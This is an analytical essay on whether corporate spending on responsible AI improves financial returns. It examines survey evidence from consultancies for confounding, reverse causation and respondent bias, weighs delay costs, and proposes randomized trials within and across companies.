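Most companies report little profit from AI, which leaves little for responsible AI to increase. In PwC's survey, 56% of chief executives said AI had brought neither higher revenue nor lower costs. ITPro reports that only one in eight had seen both benefits. *The AI trust dividend*, a PwC article by Bates and Henderson, adds that 26% had seen lower costs.

In the 2026 survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 37% of respondents attributed any EBIT to AI. Only about 6% (92 of the 1,521 respondents whose organisations regularly used AI) were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and described its value as significant. That share had not grown in a year. PwC asked chief executives about revenue and costs, while McKinsey asked people at all levels about profit, so the surveys are not directly comparable. In both, however, most respondents did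 not report a company-wide financial gain.

These figures limit how much responsible AI can earn by making other AI work better. Suppose AI adds $10 million a year to a bank's profit. Even if ethics spending caused the whole of IBM's 30% difference, it would add only $3 million. To recover $25 million a year this way, the bank would need AI that already earned

$$\frac{\$25\text{ million}}{0.30} \approx \$83\text{ million}$$

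That is 5% of EBIT for a bank with EBIT of about $1.7 billion. A smaller bank would need a much cheaper programme or have to justify the spending by the losses it prevents.

### How company size can create a link

Company size may confound the link between responsible AI spending and financial returns, meaning that the two may go together because size affects both. As mentioned earlier, 41% of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. Among companies with less than $1 billion, the share was only about 2%, according to Stanford HAI. Spending $25 million takes 2.5% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue, but less than 0.1% at one with $30 billion. McKinsey's spending threshold therefore mostly identifies large companies.

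Large companies are also more likely to be scaling AI across the business. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 54% of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were doing so, compared with a third of smaller ones.

Suppose a survey covers 100 large firms and 400 small ones, and "success" means that AI raises EBIT by more than 5%. Suppose also that 20% of the large firms and 5% of the small ones succeed, regardless of how much they spend on responsible AI.

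| | Heavy spenders | Successes | Other firms | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Small firms | 20 | 1 (5%) | 380 | 19 (5%) |
| All firms | 100 | 17 (17%) | 400 | 23 (5.75%) |

Heavy spenders succeed almost three times as often as the other firms, although the spending has no effect on success. The gap appears because large firms succeed more often, and 80% of heavy spenders are large, compared with 5% of the others. Comparing only firms of the same size would show no difference between heavy spenders and the rest. McKinsey does not report adjusting its finding for company size.

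Size alone can produce only a limited gap between heavy spenders and the rest, however. In the example, any group of firms succeeds between 5% and 20% of the time, so heavy spenders could be at most four times as likely to succeed as the rest. For size alone to produce a threefold gap, large firms would have to be at least three times as likely to succeed as small ones. Their lead in scaling AI is much smaller, at 54% against about 33%.

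But successful companies differ from others in many ways besides size. The high performers in the McKinsey survey were working to reduce more AI risks than other companies. Nearly three-quarters of them had also fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others, and they were more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on it. PwC's leading companies were 1.6 times as likely as others to have a responsible AI framework, but they also invested 2.5 times as much of their revenue in AI and were more than twice as likely to have got rid of outdated computer systems.

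A well-run company probably does all of these things, so it is hard to credit any one of them for its performance. PwC compared companies within the same industry, so its results don't simply reflect differences between, say, banks and retailers. But this doesn't separate the effect of responsible AI from that of spending more on AI. PwC found that performance was most strongly linked to using AI to find growth across industry boundaries, as when a carmaker and a healthcare provider develop a product together.

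IBM's comparison is better than McKinsey's in one respect, because the share of AI spending that goes to ethics depends less directly on company size. IBM is also more cautious about its result, saying that ethics spending explains only a "relatively modest portion" of AI's benefit and that the link most likely reflects how mature a company's use of AI is.

### When the profits come first

Higher returns may also lead to more spending on responsible AI. Suppose a bank's loan model earns an extra $10 million in its first year, and in response the board approves $1 million for validation in the second. A survey in the third year would find high returns and a well-funded programme, although the returns came first.

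In IBM's survey, 60% of executives called a lack of financial resources a key obstacle to AI ethics, so companies that already make money from AI should find it easier to pay for ethics work. IBM also found that ethics spending was 7% of AI spending in 2024, compared with the 4.3% companies had forecast. IBM suggests that early results persuaded companies to spend more. If so, some of the returns led to the spending. The programmes may also have cost more than planned.

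The McKinsey data also has a timing problem. Stanford HAI describes the responsible AI spending in that survey as money that companies expected to invest. If McKinsey compared this expected spending with profits that AI had already produced, some of that money had not yet been spent and could not have caused those profits.

Surveying the same companies more than once would help to establish whether better risk management or higher returns came first. Tinkoff and colleagues used the answers of 552 respondents who took part in both 2025 and 2026 to check changes in the size of companies' workforces. McKinsey could also examine whether companies that were managing more risks in 2025 reported higher returns a year later. But if about 6% of the 552 were high performers, that would be only about 33 respondents, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

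### One respondent's opinion, and the sponsor's interest

In most of these surveys, the same person describes both the responsible AI programme and the financial results. An optimistic executive may overrate both, which can make them look linked when they are not. In BCG's 2021 survey, 55% of companies overrated their programmes.

Suppose 100 companies are identical, but half of the respondents are optimists and half are pessimists. Each optimist has a 60% chance of calling their company's responsible AI programme mature and, independently, a 60% chance of reporting good returns. Both chances are 20% for each pessimist.

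| Respondent's description of the programme | Companies | Report good returns |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Not mature | 60 | 20 (33%) |

Companies with "mature" programmes appear to do much better, although the only difference is in the mood of the people answering.

Even a careful respondent would struggle to say how much profit AI has produced, because they would have to estimate what the company would have earned without it. A chief financial officer might have a reasonable estimate, but McKinsey's general survey also included junior staff and middle managers, who may never have seen such an estimate.

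The sponsors have an interest in the answer too. IBM's AI Ethics Board sponsored the initiative behind the IBM study, which opens with a list of IBM's services. Bates and Henderson end with a link to PwC's trust services. They argue that trust has a clear economic impact, reporting that public companies with the fewest trust concerns had shareholder returns nine percentage points higher over 12 months than those with the most. That figure is about trust in the company generally, not responsible AI. A scandal can raise trust concerns and lower a company's share price whether or not it uses AI.

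The sponsors are more likely to choose which comparisons to publish than to invent their results. If a consultancy tests 60 practices that have no effect, about three will appear to matter at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A reader who sees only those three would find them convincing. A consultancy that sells governance advice also has little reason to publish a finding that governance made no difference.

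### Reasons to think that the effect is real

There are good reasons to expect responsible AI to have some effect on returns, because companies lose money on AI that staff don't trust or that makes expensive mistakes, and testing can reduce both problems. Bates and Henderson describe a UK bank that wanted to give employees a generative AI assistant. The bank and PwC tested more than 1,400 of the assistant's outputs and improved its instructions, and its accuracy on complex tasks rose from 40% to 85%. The work was probably valuable, since an assistant that is wrong more than half the time is of little use. However, PwC was describing its own project, and the bank might have made many of the same improvements without calling them responsible AI, though it would still have had to find the errors before fixing them.

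Responsible AI may also let companies use AI in more places. In the McKinsey data, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to fully scaling AI agents, compared with 38% who named technical limitations. A bank that can record what its agents do and stop them quickly could reasonably give them more work.

Surveys with different questions and samples have found similar links. In a June survey of 2,000 technology executives (IBM, 2026), organisations that had designed control into their AI systems reported stronger performance. *AI in Motion* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) surveyed 1,006 executives and found that companies that coordinated AI governance through shared platforms had a 15% greater increase in revenue from AI and 29% lower costs from "AI irregularities".

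Chance is unlikely to explain why surveys repeatedly link responsible AI to higher returns, but the repetition does little to rule out confounding. If the companies that practise responsible AI also tend to be large and well run, every survey will find the link even if responsible AI has no effect. In *AI in Motion*, the companies with coordinated governance were also 13 times as likely to be scaling AI, which could easily account for their extra revenue.

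Mills and colleagues found that companies that prioritised expanding their responsible AI programme over expanding AI itself had nearly 30% fewer AI failures. Preparation may have prevented mistakes, but these companies may also have had fewer AI systems that could fail. Judging by the surveys, responsible AI probably raises returns at some companies, but by much less than the headline multiples suggest.

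### What delays cost

The gains from responsible AI have to cover its costs, including delays, which can cost more than staff and software. Between April and June 2026, IBM (2026) surveyed 1,667 senior executives in charge of AI, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance delayed "AI-driven action". Such delays could include the time it takes to validate a new loan model or give an AI agent permission to send a letter.

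IBM's figure is much higher than the 16% in the McKinsey data who said responsible AI policies had slowed their time to market. IBM's question covered more, including compliance checks that a bank would need even without a responsible AI programme. IBM's respondents were also responsible for getting results from AI, so they notice delays but may never hear about the failures that a review prevented. IBM doesn't report how long the delays lasted.

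Some of the delay may come from confusion about who is in charge. IBM found that 73% of respondents had defined where human oversight was mandatory, but only 61% said their organisations had clearly defined who could make decisions about AI and applied the rules consistently. Just 18% had full control over AI investment. If nobody knows who can approve a loan model, it may wait weeks before anyone tests it.

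Strong controls do not seem to prevent good results. IBM describes a "high-impact" group of executives who said 63% of their AI projects produced measurable business outcomes, compared with 43% for everyone else. The high-impact group was nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. In the same group, 96% said AI outputs could trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the others. Perhaps being able to stop an AI system makes it safer to let it act. But as EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) points out, IBM's analysis did not establish that management practices caused the differences in results.

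A company that weighs a safeguard's cost against its expected savings should include delay in the cost. In the earlier example, validating the bank's models cost $400,000 a year and saved $490,000, leaving $90,000. Suppose the bank's new models would earn $200,000 a month, and validation delays them. The bank breaks even if the delay lasts

$$\frac{\$90{,}000}{\$200{,}000\text{ per month}} = 0.45\text{ months}$$

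or about two weeks. With a delay of a month, the bank loses $110,000. This assumes that the delayed profit is gone for good, which would be true if the bank planned to replace the models on a fixed date. If each model simply starts and finishes a month later, the delay costs much less.

A bank can often shorten the wait for a review without weakening the review itself. Bates and Henderson mention a large bank that used software to read details of its AI systems from their code and generate the risk assessments, which saved manual work and made the documents more consistent.

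### Evidence from share prices and academic research

Share prices offer a way round the problem of executives judging their own companies. In an event study, researchers compare a company's share return on the day of an announcement with the return they would have expected given the rest of the market:

$$\text{abnormal return} = \text{actual return} - \text{expected return}$$

In *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, Kurter and Bhatti studied 138 announcements made from 2019 to 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest London-listed companies. They measured abnormal returns, so if a bank's shares rose 1% on a day when the market's movement would normally lift them 0.8%, the abnormal return was 0.2%. The average abnormal return on the day of an announcement was 0.114%, which was not statistically significant.

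Those announcements were about AI investment in general, and any effect of responsible AI would probably be smaller and harder to find. If a company's daily return typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points for unrelated reasons, the average over 138 announcements has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. For a company worth £10 billion, that is £25 million, so a study could miss a responsible AI programme that added £20 million to the value of each company that size. Investors would also be reacting to a company's promises before they could know whether it would keep them.

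*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) examines whether investors treat AI risks as financially important. The study identified 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025 and used software to group them by topic, producing measures of news about four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. The study then tested whether companies whose shares were more exposed to each kind of news earned different returns on average.

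The results depended on the kind of risk, but at least one of the four was linked to returns. If investors demand a higher return for holding shares exposed to a risk, a company that reduces its exposure could raise money more cheaply. That would be a financial benefit of responsible AI that executives might not notice when answering a survey. However, the study measured exposure to news and did not test whether companies with better safeguards were less exposed. The categories are also loose. The "misinformation" measure was closely related to news about AI governance and regulation, and high values tended to indicate clearer policy.

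Academic research on responsible AI is more encouraging. University of Westminster's *Westminster research finds that companies prioritising ethics in AI are more productive* (2026) reports on a study by Mengran Xiong and colleagues in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Product Innovation Management*. The study linked companies' attention to responsible AI with higher productivity and more innovation. These outcomes are closer to profit than an executive's opinion of a programme, and the researchers work at universities, not consultancies. But a company can pay attention to responsible AI without testing its models properly, and innovative companies may pay more attention to it because they have more AI. A company can also produce more innovations without earning enough from them to cover their cost.

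### Studies that could settle the question

A company could get better evidence from its own business units. Suppose a large bank has 12 units that use AI, including mortgages, credit cards and personal loans. Each quarter, it introduces independent model reviews in three more units, chosen by lot, until every unit has them after a year. In the meantime, the bank can compare the returns of units that have started with those of units still waiting. Company size cannot explain a difference, because all the units belong to the same bank. Drawing lots also keeps the bank from choosing its most profitable units to go first.

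Suppose profit per loan application rises from $40 to $46 in the units with reviews, and from $40 to $44 in those still waiting. The estimated effect of the reviews is

$$(\$46 - \$40) - (\$44 - \$40) = \$2$$

The $4 rise in the waiting units presumably came from something else, such as lower interest rates. If the reviews cost $0.50 per application, the bank's net gain is $1.50 per application, or $300,000 a year on 200,000 applications.

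Before starting, the bank should write down which result matters most, when it will measure it and how. Operating profit after the cost of the reviews would be a sensible choice, with launch times, bad loans and complaints as secondary results. Otherwise, somebody could look through 20 measures afterwards and report the best one. Even if the reviews did nothing, and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be

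$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The responsible AI team should not do the analysis either, because its budget may depend on the answer.

A trial like this still has weaknesses. With only twelve units, one large corporate default could hide the effect of the reviews. Developers in the waiting units may borrow the reviewers' checklists, which would make the reviews look less useful than they are. Bad loans take years to appear. If the yearly chance of an expensive discrimination case is 2%, there is a 96% chance that none will happen in two years. The trial could therefore measure everyday gains and costs, but the bank would have to estimate separately how well the reviews protect it against rare disasters.

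Researchers could also run a trial across companies, for example by offering free help with responsible AI to a random half of those that apply. If the main outcome were as rare as becoming a high performer, the trial would need about 2,400 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 9%. McKinsey's whole survey had 1,719 participants. Researchers could avoid relying on such a rare outcome by measuring something every company has, such as the change in profit per employee in its audited accounts, but these figures vary a lot for reasons unrelated to AI.

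The EU AI Act may create a useful comparison without a trial, because credit models launched before its December 2027 deadline can avoid the new duties. Researchers could compare the later profits of lenders that launched models shortly before the deadline with the profits of those that launched shortly after. The comparison could be biased, because lenders can choose when to launch, and those that hurry to avoid the rules may differ from those that don't.
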